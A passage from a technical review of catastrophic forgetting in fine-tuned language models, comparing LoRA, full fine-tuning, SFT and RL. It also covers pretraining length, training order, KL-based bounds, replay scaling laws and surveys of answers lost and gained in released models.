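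The threshold can be well below σ₁. For a large square matrix of independent random numbers, scaled so that σ₁ is 2, the threshold is 1. Adding a term of strength 1.5 to this matrix produces a singular value of about 2.17, even though the new term is weaker than the strongest original one.

The point z₀ has to be slightly above σ₁ because φ is infinite at σ₁. Moving z₀ from 0.01% to 3% above σ₁ changed the threshold by a median factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in the main models. This matters because Xie and Alanwar count a prediction as correct if it is within a factor of two. They scaled the updates of 18 LoRA adapters up and down and recorded the scale at which the first intruder appeared in each layer. The formula was correct for 82% of layers. Assigning every layer the median threshold measured for its adapter was correct for 83%, but this requires measuring the thresholds in advance and cannot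 rank the layers. Using σ₁ as the threshold was correct for 71% and ranked the layers slightly better than the formula.

The link with forgetting is more impressive. Across 16 adapters, the scale at which the model became much worse at predicting Wikipedia text had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the median measured threshold. Xie and Alanwar also strengthened the update either only in layers predicted to be above their thresholds or only in layers predicted to be below them, keeping the total update size the same. In one Mistral model, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they strengthened the layers above and to 39 when they strengthened the layers below. In Qwen and Llama models, the difference was only about 1.5-fold.

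Full fine-tuning stayed far below the thresholds because it spread its update over hundreds of directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest new direction typically reached 0.5% of the threshold.

A lower learning rate worked as well as a limit calculated from the thresholds. Ordinary LoRA training on mathematics raised Mistral's perplexity on Wikipedia by 4.71. Limiting the strength of each layer's update reduced this increase to 1.77, and halving the learning rate reduced it to 1.12. Both changes slightly improved performance on mathematics, so the reduced forgetting was not a result of learning less. Applying the same limit to every layer worked about as well as setting it layer by layer. The thresholds can indicate which models need a weaker update, but the strength of an update is only known after training, so using them requires one earlier run for calibration.

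### Length of pretraining

More pretraining makes a model better, but it can also leave the model worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning. After both were fine-tuned on Anthropic-HH, it did up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on standard tests such as ARC, a set of science questions. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

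They tuned the learning rate for each checkpoint to maximize performance on the new task. The model that lost more of its earlier skills also learned less of the new task, so extra learning can't explain its losses. When they fine-tuned the same checkpoints to work with images, the new skill kept improving with longer pretraining while some old skills declined. This could partly be an ordinary trade-off between learning the new skill and keeping the old ones.

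Overtraining did not appear in 7-billion-weight OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. OLMo-1B reached the turning point at about 2,500 tokens per weight, while these larger models had at most about 430. If this ratio is what matters, a 7-billion-weight model would reach the turning point at around 17 trillion tokens.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues attribute the effect to models becoming more sensitive to weight changes as pretraining continues. They pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer the pretraining had been, and eventually the extra damage outweighed the improvement from longer pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern. Tuning the learning rate for the new task prevented the eventual decline on some datasets but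 not on others.

A two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. It learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ removes an error of σ², but it requires larger weights in both layers, and each layer multiplies the noise in the other. With d inputs and noise of variance γ², this adds an error of 2dγ²σ, so the feature helps only if σ is greater than 2dγ². If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the error by 0.5, while learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Longer pretraining adds weaker features, which eventually add more error than they remove.

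Rofin and colleagues argue that the falling learning rate, rather than the number of tokens alone, makes models fragile. Gradient descent multiplies the distance from a minimum by 1 − ηh at each step, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature, so it is unstable if h exceeds 2/η. A learning rate of 0.001 keeps the model out of regions with curvature above 2,000. Lowering the rate to 0.0001, as developers typically do towards the end of pretraining, raises this limit to 20,000. The limits differ for Adam, but the same idea may apply.

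SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B are useful test cases because their developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining. The models' sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply once it began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues used a fixed fine-tuning learning rate for this test and did not match the checkpoints for performance on the new task. They say they can't prove causation.

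Experiments that directly vary the pretraining schedule give stronger evidence. Watts and colleagues trained small OLMo models and lowered the learning rate over different shares of the run. Lowering it over the last 20% gave the best pretrained model, but lowering it over only the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. A higher peak rate also improved the trade-off, even when it made the pretrained model slightly worse. These comparisons account for how much each model learned.

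The learning rate may not be the whole explanation, though. In the controlled runs by Springer, Goyal and colleagues, the learning rate fell to zero for every model, yet models trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. Longer runs also spend more steps at low rates, so this result doesn't fully separate the effect of the learning rate from that of longer pretraining. Limited capacity, which Marek and colleagues studied, could also contribute.

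### Order of training

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on one safety dataset and one general-ability dataset, in both orders. The safety datasets were ToxiGen (recognising toxic statements), BBQ (avoiding social bias) and SaFeRDialogues (responding well to criticism of an unsafe remark). Every dataset had 2,261 examples, and each stage lasted 100 steps at the same learning rate. The first number in each cell is the loss of safety accuracy, in percentage points, when safety training came first. The second is the loss of general ability when general-ability training came first.

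| | ToxiGen | BBQ | SaFeRDialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 6.9; 0.1 | 43.5; 1.0 | 3.2; 0.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.0; −0.1 | 46.9; 16.9 | 0.8; 0.0 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 38.1; 9.3 | 13.5; 7.4 | 4.4; −1.0 |

In all nine pairs, the models lost more accuracy on the safety task than on the other task, with average losses of 17.9 and 3.8 points. But they also had more safety accuracy to lose. On the yes-or-no questions of CommonsenseQA 2.0, accuracy started at only 61%, and guessing gives 50%. Training on ToxiGen afterwards lowered it by 9.3 points, which was 84% of the advantage over guessing. In the opposite order, accuracy on ToxiGen fell by 38.1 points, or 92% of its advantage over guessing. The two losses were therefore much closer as shares of that advantage than in points.

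Ung and colleagues did not match the runs on new-task learning, but the final scores allow a rough comparison. A model trained on ARC and then BBQ scored 76% on ARC and 98% on BBQ. In the opposite order, it scored 78% on ARC and 55% on BBQ. Training on safety (BBQ) last was clearly better here, since general ability (ARC) hardly changed. With CommonsenseQA and BBQ, the order mostly determined which skill the model lost.

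They suggest that safety training leaves the model at a sharper minimum. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was higher after training on ToxiGen or BBQ than after training on any of the general sets, and it was lower for SaFeRDialogues, the safety set the models forgot least. This agrees with the largest-eigenvalue bound. A higher learning rate in the second stage also increased forgetting.

The choice of safety test can affect such conclusions. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that fine-tuned models sometimes give incoherent answers to safety prompts, which automated judges can't rate reliably. They recommend setting a target level for the new skill, then comparing the safety of models trained to reach it.

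A later stage of training can also restore some of what an earlier one removed. *CapTrack* (2026) studied models trained further on legal and medical data. Instruction tuning caused the most forgetting. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, caused much less when applied to the original model. When applied after instruction tuning, it partly reversed the losses. The recovery was clearest in the models' default behaviour, such as their willingness to answer.

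## Experiments comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning

Even when SFT and on-policy RL teach a model a new task equally well, RL usually does less damage to the model's old skills. Researchers disagree about why RL preserves these skills better, and to what extent.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. For RL on the language model, they used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer relative to the group's average. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. As the new skill improved, scores on earlier skills hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT,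 most sharply after training on mathematics.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four Llama and Qwen models. The answers used for SFT came from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. One of the new tasks was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Each cell shows the gain on the new task in percentage points, followed by the average loss on other tasks.

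| New task | Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | Llama-3.1-8B, RL | Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | Qwen2.5-7B, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 25.2; 27.8 | 18.4; 3.4 | 24.2; 5.6 | 17.0; 0.2 |
| General knowledge | 11.1; 38.5 | 14.6; −0.2 | 9.4; 14.6 | 8.4; 0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5; 36.4 | 60.4; −0.5 | 10.4; 29.2 | 29.2; −0.3 |

Models learned more instruction-following from SFT than from RL, so some of the extra forgetting from SFT on that task may have come from learning more. That can't explain the extra forgetting from SFT on Countdown, where models learned more than twice as much from RL as from SFT without losing earlier skills.

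### The ParityMNIST experiment

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whichever method causes it, and proposed KL(before‖after) measured on the new task. To test it on many runs, they used a small image classifier and a task called ParityMNIST. The input is a handwritten digit, and any digit of the same parity is a correct answer, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4.

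They first trained the network on 500 of these images, labelled with random digits of the right parity, and 500 pictures of clothing. Then they fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. RL rewarded any digit of the right parity. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. A third version used "oracle" labels, which stay as close as possible to the original model. In effect, these come from taking the model's probabilities, removing the digits of the wrong parity and rescaling the rest.

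The choice of labels can greatly change the divergence. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.16 for each even digit and 0.04 for each odd one, and fine-tuning raises its accuracy on even digits from 80% to 99%. If the fine-tuned model spreads the 99% evenly over the five even digits, KL(before‖after) is 0.43 nats. If it gives 0 a probability of 0.982 and every other digit 0.002, accuracy is still 99% but the divergence is 3.1 nats.

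RL caused less forgetting than SFT with arbitrary labels, but SFT with oracle labels caused the least. In a further test, SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL. Training on fixed labels therefore does not in itself cause more forgetting than RL.

When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against new-task KL, all the methods fell on one curve, and a quadratic fit explained 96% of the variance. Weight changes weighted by the old task's Fisher matrix explained only 58%, perhaps because this measure approximates forgetting after small updates and many of these updates may have been too large. The comparison did not include KL on the old data, which the researchers consider infeasible to measure for large models with countless earlier skills.

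In the language models, the same kind of fit had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the scatter to measurement noise, noting that the errors average zero. But this is true of any least-squares fit with a constant term, so it is not evidence that the errors are noise.

### Why on-policy training stays close

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.4, B 0.1 and C 0.5, and only A and B are correct. Removing C and rescaling gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that give wrong answers zero probability, this one has the smallest KL(after‖before), here 0.69 nats. SFT with B as the only label would lead to 2.30 nats.

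They also state that RL with a 0-or-1 reward converges to this nearest solution, but the main proof assumes that each update fits the rescaled distribution completely. A real policy-gradient step fits it only partly, which changes the result even in the three-answer example. If the model has one adjustable score per answer, each step raises the score of a correct answer in proportion to its current probability, so A's lead over B keeps growing. By the time gradient flow reaches 99% accuracy, A has a probability of about 0.96 and B about 0.03. The divergence is then 0.76, while the minimum for that accuracy is 0.64.

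RL keeps the model fairly close to the original here, but not as close as possible. The model also gradually loses the rarer of two correct solutions, which is a form of forgetting within the new task.

### New-task KL does not bound forgetting

It would not be surprising if KL divergence on old data predicted forgetting, since the two are nearly the same for small updates, but KL divergence on new data has no such link to forgetting.

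Suppose a model has two weights, u and v. Its log-odds of answering "yes" are u + v on the new prompt and u − v on the old one, where "yes" is correct. At u = 2, v = 0, the model answers "yes" with probability 0.88 on both prompts. Changing the weights to u = 0, v = 2 leaves that probability unchanged on the new prompt, so the new-task KL is zero. On the old prompt, the probability falls to 0.12 and the loss rises from 0.13 to 2.13.

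Gradient descent on the new prompt would change u and v equally here, so it would never make this move. But changing the optimizer alone can change how much is forgotten at the same new-task KL. Suppose instead that the log-odds are u + 0.1v on the new prompt and 2 − 2v on the old one, with both weights starting at 0. To raise the new log-odds by 1.1, gradient descent changes u by 1.09 and v by 0.11, while Adam, which evens out the step sizes, changes both by about 1. The new-task KL is the same, but the old log-odds fall by 0.22 with gradient descent and by 2 with Adam.

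Any relation between new-task KL and forgetting must therefore come from how the model is trained and how the tasks overlap inside it. ParityMNIST used the same network and the same two tasks throughout, so it could not show whether the same curve applies to other networks or tasks.

### Tests in language models

Chen and colleagues measured new-task KL in two of their smaller models, each trained in three ways on three tasks. Across all 18 runs, the correlation between this KL and forgetting was 0.52. This figure understates the relation because it pools tasks on which KL has very different scales. KL reached 1,255 on Countdown but never exceeded 48.4 on general knowledge. Within individual tasks, the correlation in their data was 0.75 for instruction-following and 0.90 for both Countdown and general knowledge.

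Most of this correlation comes from the gap between RL and SFT. Chen and colleagues also ran "Self-SFT", which trains on correct answers from the initial model instead of the larger Llama. Between the two kinds of SFT, the run with the larger new-task KL divergence forgot more in only two of six comparisons, so KL could not be used to rank the SFT runs by forgetting.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the relation without RL. They trained two models on synthetic news and on biomedical documents, and measured forgetting in instruction-following and mathematics. After training on news, all four correlations were positive, between 0.22 and 0.54. After training on biomedical documents, three of the four were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55. Each correlation rests on only six points, so it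 would have to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. These results don't refute the relation, but they don't support calling it a law.

### Which part of RL protects old skills

RL differs from SFT in several ways, and the experiments rule out some of them as the main reason the two methods forget different amounts. One that they rule out is the KL penalty, which many RL methods include to keep the model near its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty in their language-model and robot runs. Chen and colleagues used one, but removing it made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on instruction-following.

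Unlike SFT, RL can push the model away from wrong answers, but this does not explain their different trade-offs. On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues found similar trade-offs for GRPO and a version of RL that learns only from correct answers. SimPO, which learns from fixed pairs of right and wrong answers, behaved like SFT. Sparse updates are not the explanation either. RL seemed to leave many weights unchanged only because the low-precision number format rounded small changes away. With higher precision, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

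The remaining possible explanation is the source of the training answers, and how recently they were generated seems to matter. Self-SFT trains on the model's own answers but still caused severe forgetting. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, the model forgot little or nothing and learned about as much as with ordinary SFT, or more.

A likely reason is that the average of ∇log p over a model's own current answers is zero. Once all those answers are correct, an on-policy update that rewards correct answers therefore averages to zero. SFT on stored answers keeps raising the probability of those particular answers, even if the model already solves the task in other ways.

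### Forward and reverse KL

RL causes less forgetting than SFT, although their objectives suggest it should cause more. SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(target‖model), which heavily penalises a model for missing anything in the target. RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse, KL(model‖target), where the target is the original model's distribution reweighted towards answers with higher reward. Reverse KL allows the model to settle on one part of the target.

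Chen and colleagues examined this puzzle in a simulation in which bell curves stand for old and new behaviour. With one bell curve, the model had to leave the old behaviour to reach the new one. It lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old curve under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. With two bell curves, the model lost 0.12 under forward KL, while reverse KL moved one curve to the new target and left the other almost unchanged. When the new target was further away, reverse KL caused forgetting too.

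*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves theorems about the two-curve model. Let β be the share of probability that the model gives to the old behaviour. If SFT uses only new data, the loss is lowest at β = 0, even if the model already represents both behaviours perfectly. If the two behaviours don't overlap at all, the loss contains the term −log(1 − β), which grows with β. For reverse KL, the paper assumes a target that gives the old behaviour a share α, and proves that the loss is lowest at β = α.

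This comparison changes the target along with the direction. A fairer one gives both directions the same target:

| | Best β if the target is new behaviour only | Best β if the target has an old share α |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0 | α |
| Reverse KL | 0 | α |

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan themselves prove the top-right entry, which is the effect of replay on SFT. The bottom-left entry follows because KL is zero only if the two distributions are identical. So in this model, the old behaviour survives at the optimum because the target contains it, whichever direction of KL is used.

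The direction of the KL divergence can still affect the path training takes. Reverse KL relies on the model's own samples, and if β is 0.01, about half of all batches of 64 samples contain no old behaviour. Replacing 5% of the samples with examples of old behaviour reduces that share to 2%, and Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show how to reweight the samples so that the objective stays the same.

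A larger gap in the theory is that it does not model different prompts. It treats old and new behaviours as competing answers to a single question, whereas a model fine-tuned on chemistry usually has to keep skills needed for other prompts. RL without a KL penalty also has no target that includes the old behaviour, yet it caused little forgetting in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues.

### Forgetting over a series of RL tasks

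RL can still cause forgetting, despite its advantage over supervised fine-tuning. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose tasks that the models were initially weak at. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B. GSPO is another RL algorithm, and CPO is their own method.

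| Method | Average accuracy right after learning each task | Average accuracy after all five | Average on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 59.5% |
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | – |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

GRPO lost about 11 points on the five tasks and 6 on other benchmarks, while SFT lost twice as much on both. These results support the earlier finding that RL forgets less than SFT, but GRPO's losses are serious enough to contradict the idea that RL resists forgetting well enough to need no protection.

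Luo and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty can't reliably prevent forgetting because it applies to the current task's prompts. In this model the penalty reduced forgetting from 10.9 to 6.5 points and slightly reduced learning, but they report no consistent benefit across model sizes.

They also prove a bound that uses old prompts. Let D be the average KL(before‖after) per token, measured on old prompts and answers that the old model writes. If an answer has at most H tokens and rewards differ by at most B, then

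change in expected old reward ≤ B √(HD/2).

The proof has three steps:

1. The expected reward changes by at most B times the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of answers.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the old and new distributions over whole answers.
3. That divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token, or HD.

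The bound holds for updates of any size and does not require the model to start at an optimum. But it is loose for long answers. For a 500-token answer with a reward of 0 or 1, D must be below 0.00004 nats to guarantee a loss of at most 10 percentage points. Above 0.004 nats, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, so it gives no useful guarantee.

CPO replaces this constraint with one that needs no old data. It penalises later changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks, on the theory that a weight's large movement roughly indicates a large Fisher value. Protecting an equal number of random weights left final accuracy at 56.2%, almost the same as GSPO's, so the choice of weights mattered.

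### On-policy self-distillation

In self-distillation, the same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher receives extra information, such as a worked solution, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities without that information. In the on-policy version, the student generates the answers and the teacher provides a target at every token, which gives much more detailed feedback than a single reward per answer.

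Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan analyse one such method, SDFT, in their two-curve model. The student converges to the behaviour that the demonstrations induce if the demonstrations keep a steady influence on the teacher and training starts close enough to that behaviour. How much old behaviour the student keeps then depends on how much the teacher keeps.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested a similar method, SDPO, on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. After the first task, SDPO with a fixed teacher scored 56.4% on competition mathematics, against 44.7% for GRPO and 32.7% before training. After all four tasks, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% before training. GRPO finished above the original model in every category. With a teacher that moved 5% of the way towards the student at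 each update, SDPO collapsed almost completely after the third task.

Their explanation again uses the nearest correct solution. In the three-answer example, that solution gave A 0.8 and B 0.2, with a divergence of 0.69. A teacher that has just read a worked solution leading to B might instead give A 0.1 and B 0.9, which is equally accurate but has a divergence of 1.84. Wang and colleagues prove that the excess, here 1.15, always equals the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution to the nearest one with the same success rate. The identity is exact, but inferring more forgetting from this excess relies on the disputed relation between forgetting and new-task KL.

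Sampling from the current model is therefore not enough to protect old skills, nor is it necessary, as the oracle labels showed in the small classifier. An example in language models is DiSC, a self-distillation method from Padmanabhan and colleagues that uses fixed documents. The teacher reads the earlier sentences of a document, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions for a later sentence without seeing the earlier ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, DiSC raised accuracy on questions about the synthetic news from 15.5% to 44.2%, while accuracy on mathematics fell from 49.9% to 44.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning at the learning rate that taught the most news reached 40.9% on the news and reduced mathematics to 24.5%. At a lower rate, it preserved mathematics about as well as DiSC but reached only 36.3% on the news.

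## Scaling laws and surveys of released models

Comparing two training methods shows which one causes more forgetting, but developers also want to know how much forgetting to expect before they start a run. To estimate this, some researchers fit formulas to the results of many training runs, and others test released models before and after each stage of training.

### How researchers fit a scaling law

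A scaling law is a formula for how a model's loss depends on quantities such as its size or the amount of training data. Most are power laws, for example

L = E + A/N^α,

where N is the number of weights, E is the loss that remains at any size, and A and α are constants. Suppose the loss is 0.4 above E with 100 million weights and 0.2 above E with a billion. A tenfold increase in size halves the excess, so α is log 2/log 10, or about 0.30. The formula then predicts an excess of 0.1 at ten billion weights.

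When there are more runs than constants, no choice of constants matches every measurement, so researchers pick the ones with the smallest total error. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, compare the logarithms of predicted and measured losses and limit the influence of outliers. They start the search for constants from many points, because a single search can end at a poor fit. This procedure assumes the formula's general form and doesn't test why the loss follows it. Several forms may fit the same runs almost equally well.

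### Steps and trained weights

Kalajdzievski (2024) published the first scaling law for forgetting in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*. He trained Llama-2-7B-chat with LoRA for 260 steps, either on OpenOrca, a set of instructions with answers from GPT models, or on 100 news articles that appeared after the model's release. The LoRA rank ranged from 8 to 256, so the number of trained weights varied 32-fold.

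Kalajdzievski measured forgetting on Wikipedia text, with the original model's predictions as the correct answers. This figure is above zero even before fine-tuning because the original model isn't certain of its own predictions. It rose in a nearly straight line as the loss on the new data fell:

forgetting = s − c × (fine-tuning loss).

The slope c was 1.73 for OpenOrca and 1.06 for the news, so each drop of 0.1 nats in the new loss came with 0.17 or 0.11 nats of extra forgetting. The line explained 94.5% of the variance for OpenOrca and 97.4% for the news, across all ranks. The fine-tuning loss itself followed a power law in the number of trained weights P and the number of steps n:

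fine-tuning loss = c′ [(a/P)^α + (b/n)^β]^ρ + s′.

Substituting a formula of this kind into the first equation gives an equation that predicts forgetting from P and n alone. With some of the constants refitted, the combined equation explained 96.0% and 97.7% of the variance.

Kalajdzievski concludes that developers can't avoid forgetting by stopping early or training fewer weights, because both only reduce learning. That is a fair reading of these runs, but they differed only in rank and training length. A different learning rate or some replay can change how much a model forgets for the same amount of learning. The straight line also tended to underestimate forgetting in tests with very different numbers of trained weights and other fine-tuning methods.

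A scaling law for Wikipedia text may not apply to other skills. Training on news hurt the model's answers to science questions more than training on OpenOrca did, but it weakened the model's refusals less. Of 50 harmful requests, the original model refused 32, the model trained on news refused 24, and the model trained on OpenOrca refused 16.

### Mixing in old data

Bethune and colleagues added replay to the formula. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, with between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of each. Old data made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the mixture, for a total of 1,500 runs. They measured each model at the point where its loss on unseen new text was lowest. The rise in pretraining loss was close to

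forgetting = A D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E,

where D is the number of distinct new tokens, p is the share of old data and N is the number of weights. Forgetting grows with D because a model with more new data can train for longer before it overfits. Old data has the same effect in the formula as a larger model.

For scientific papers from ArXiv, the fitted constants are A = 1,523, B = 544, α = 0.74, β = 0.30 and E = 0.06. Take the smallest model and 30 million new tokens. Then D^β is about 175 and N^α about 430,000, so without old data the first term is 1,523 × 175/430,000 = 0.62. Adding E gives a rise of 0.68 nats, which means that the probability of the correct next token typically falls by half. With 1% old data, 1 + Bp is 6.44. The first term is then divided by 6.44^0.74, or about 4, and the total drops to 0.22. The same calculation for other shares and for the largest model gives:

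| Old data in the mixture | Forgetting, 41 million weights | Forgetting, 1.27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.06 |

By Bethune and colleagues' formula, including 1% pretraining data removes about two thirds of the forgetting in the smallest model, although they write that it "prevents" forgetting. The benefit depends on the new text. For a set of mathematics problems, which differ greatly from the pretraining data, predicted forgetting in that model falls from 1.82 to 0.12. For Wikipedia, it falls only from 0.17 to 0.11.

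The constant E is between 0.05 and 0.06 for every kind of text, and no amount of replay removes it. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the fine-tuning learning rate, which was higher than the rate at the end of pretraining. If they are right, further training on only old data would also raise the loss slightly.

Replay barely reduced new-task performance, and sometimes improved it when new data were scarce. It also required little old text. In one run with 1% replay, the model had seen only about 600,000 old tokens by the time it performed best. A very small store of old text was enough for short runs, but in long runs the model saw the same passages so often that it overfitted to them and forgot more.

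The formula's average error was 0.49% of the total loss, which is a larger share of the rise. To test extrapolation, Bethune and colleagues fitted the constants to models with up to 334 million weights and 3 million new tokens, then used the formula to predict the loss of the two larger models, trained on 9 or 30 million tokens. The average error was 0.83%. If the total loss is 3 nats, that is 0.025 nats, almost a quarter of the 0.11 rise in the table. The formula is therefore accurate enough to show that a large model will forget much less than a small one, but not to predict small amounts of forgetting precisely.

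Part of the apparent effect of size may come from the learning rate, because Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned the larger models at a lower rate. They set each model's rate to one thirtieth of its peak pretraining rate, which was 0.001 for the three smaller models and 0.0003 for the two larger ones.

The two laws also give different predictions for much longer training. In Kalajdzievski's formula, forgetting levels off as the number of steps grows, whereas in Bethune and colleagues' formula it grows without limit as the amount of new data increases. Each formula fits its own experiments closely, so a good fit does not guarantee accurate predictions outside the range of the runs used to fit it.

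### Full models and one-sided training

Bethune and colleagues suggest that small models forget more because they must divide a limited capacity between old and new text. Marek and colleagues tested this idea with models small enough to fill up. One had 6 million weights, which can store at most 3 megabytes at the 2 to 4 bits per weight typical of language models. The team trained this model on mixtures of English and Spanish until it stopped improving, and no mixture gave a low loss on both languages. The model learned the two languages together, so the order of training can't explain this result.

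They then fine-tuned models until they reached a fixed loss on Spanish. Models of the same size forgot more if they had been pretrained longer. Among models with equal pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. A strong penalty on changes to old predictions reduced forgetting, but small or long-trained models then failed to reach the target loss within 100 passes through the data. The effect of pretraining length could also come from the greater sensitivity to weight changes that Springer, Goyal and colleagues found, so the experiment with language mixtures is better evidence for a limit on capacity.

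When models had spare capacity, forgetting depended more on how they were trained than on their size. Across models of different sizes trained on mathematics, replay reduced forgetting far more than extra weights did. Replay also allowed fast training at a high learning rate, which would otherwise have caused severe forgetting.

Replay doesn't require the original data, because a language model can write its own:

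1. Before fine-tuning, save a frozen copy of the model.
2. Sample text from the copy.
3. Train on the new data, with a penalty on KL(before‖after) measured on the sampled text.

A model with 2 million weights learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. It lost each skill when it learned the next, but kept all four with self-generated replay. When a model with 205 million weights learned mathematics, replaying self-generated text protected its old skills about as well as replaying real pretraining text.

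Chat models are harder to sample from, since they normally respond to a user. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the start-of-text marker, and it wrote text resembling pretraining data, including a medical abstract and the start of a Python program. With the penalty on such text, the model learned Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell.

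Text from another model's pretraining data worked equally well with the KL penalty. But ordinary next-token training on that text caused more forgetting than fine-tuning with no replay, probably because the model had to learn the unfamiliar text as another new task. The penalty only discourages changes to the model's earlier predictions.

By default, these experiments replayed one old sequence for every four new ones, which is more replay than Bethune and colleagues used. Most of the models had 46 million weights or fewer, and only the Verilog test used a model with a billion. Marek and colleagues also inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss without measuring it directly. Still, developers have trained some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, far more than the 17,000 that nearly filled the 6-million-weight model, so limited capacity may matter in practice.

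### Lost and gained answers

Scaling laws predict average loss, which can hide changes in individual answers. When Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 6,400 OpenOrca examples, the model's accuracy on difficult science questions barely changed, from 54.1% to 52.0%. But only 67.2% of its answers matched the original model's. Some of the changed answers may have gone from one wrong option to another, so the share of questions that went from right to wrong could be anywhere from 2% to 17%.

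Harmon and colleagues answered this kind of question for about 30 pairs of released models by comparing each answer before and after training. Their correction for guessing, described earlier, subtracts the same amount from the losses and the gains. It also estimates the share of questions the original model answered correctly without guessing, which is the most it could forget. With k options, this share is (k × accuracy − 1)/(k − 1), so a model that scores 80% on four-option questions answered about 73% correctly without guessing.

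The table shows the ranges in the October 2025 version of the survey, which used 12 benchmarks. The percentages are shares of all questions, after the correction.

| Training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | 6.4–8.0% | 4.2–6.2% |
| Further pretraining on mathematics (one model) | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
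| Reasoning training of a chat model, little data | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, much data | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

Harmon and colleagues call losses below 10% low and those above 20% high. By this standard, most released models had low or moderate losses, which were smaller than earlier research on forgetting had suggested. Larger models usually lost less. Instruction tuning made the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lose 8.5% of answers, compared with 6.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

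A model's average score can barely change even when fine-tuning changes many of its answers. Instruction tuning moved the estimated knowledge of the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Coder only from 66.2% to 65.8%, but the model lost the answers to 8.9% of the questions and gained the answers to 8.6%. Many of the gains were in mathematics, while in the "culture" group it lost 16.6% and gained 2.8%. Losses and gains can also cancel within one subject. In the liberal arts, the general Qwen2.5-14B lost the answers to 5.3% of the questions and gained the answers to 5.6%.

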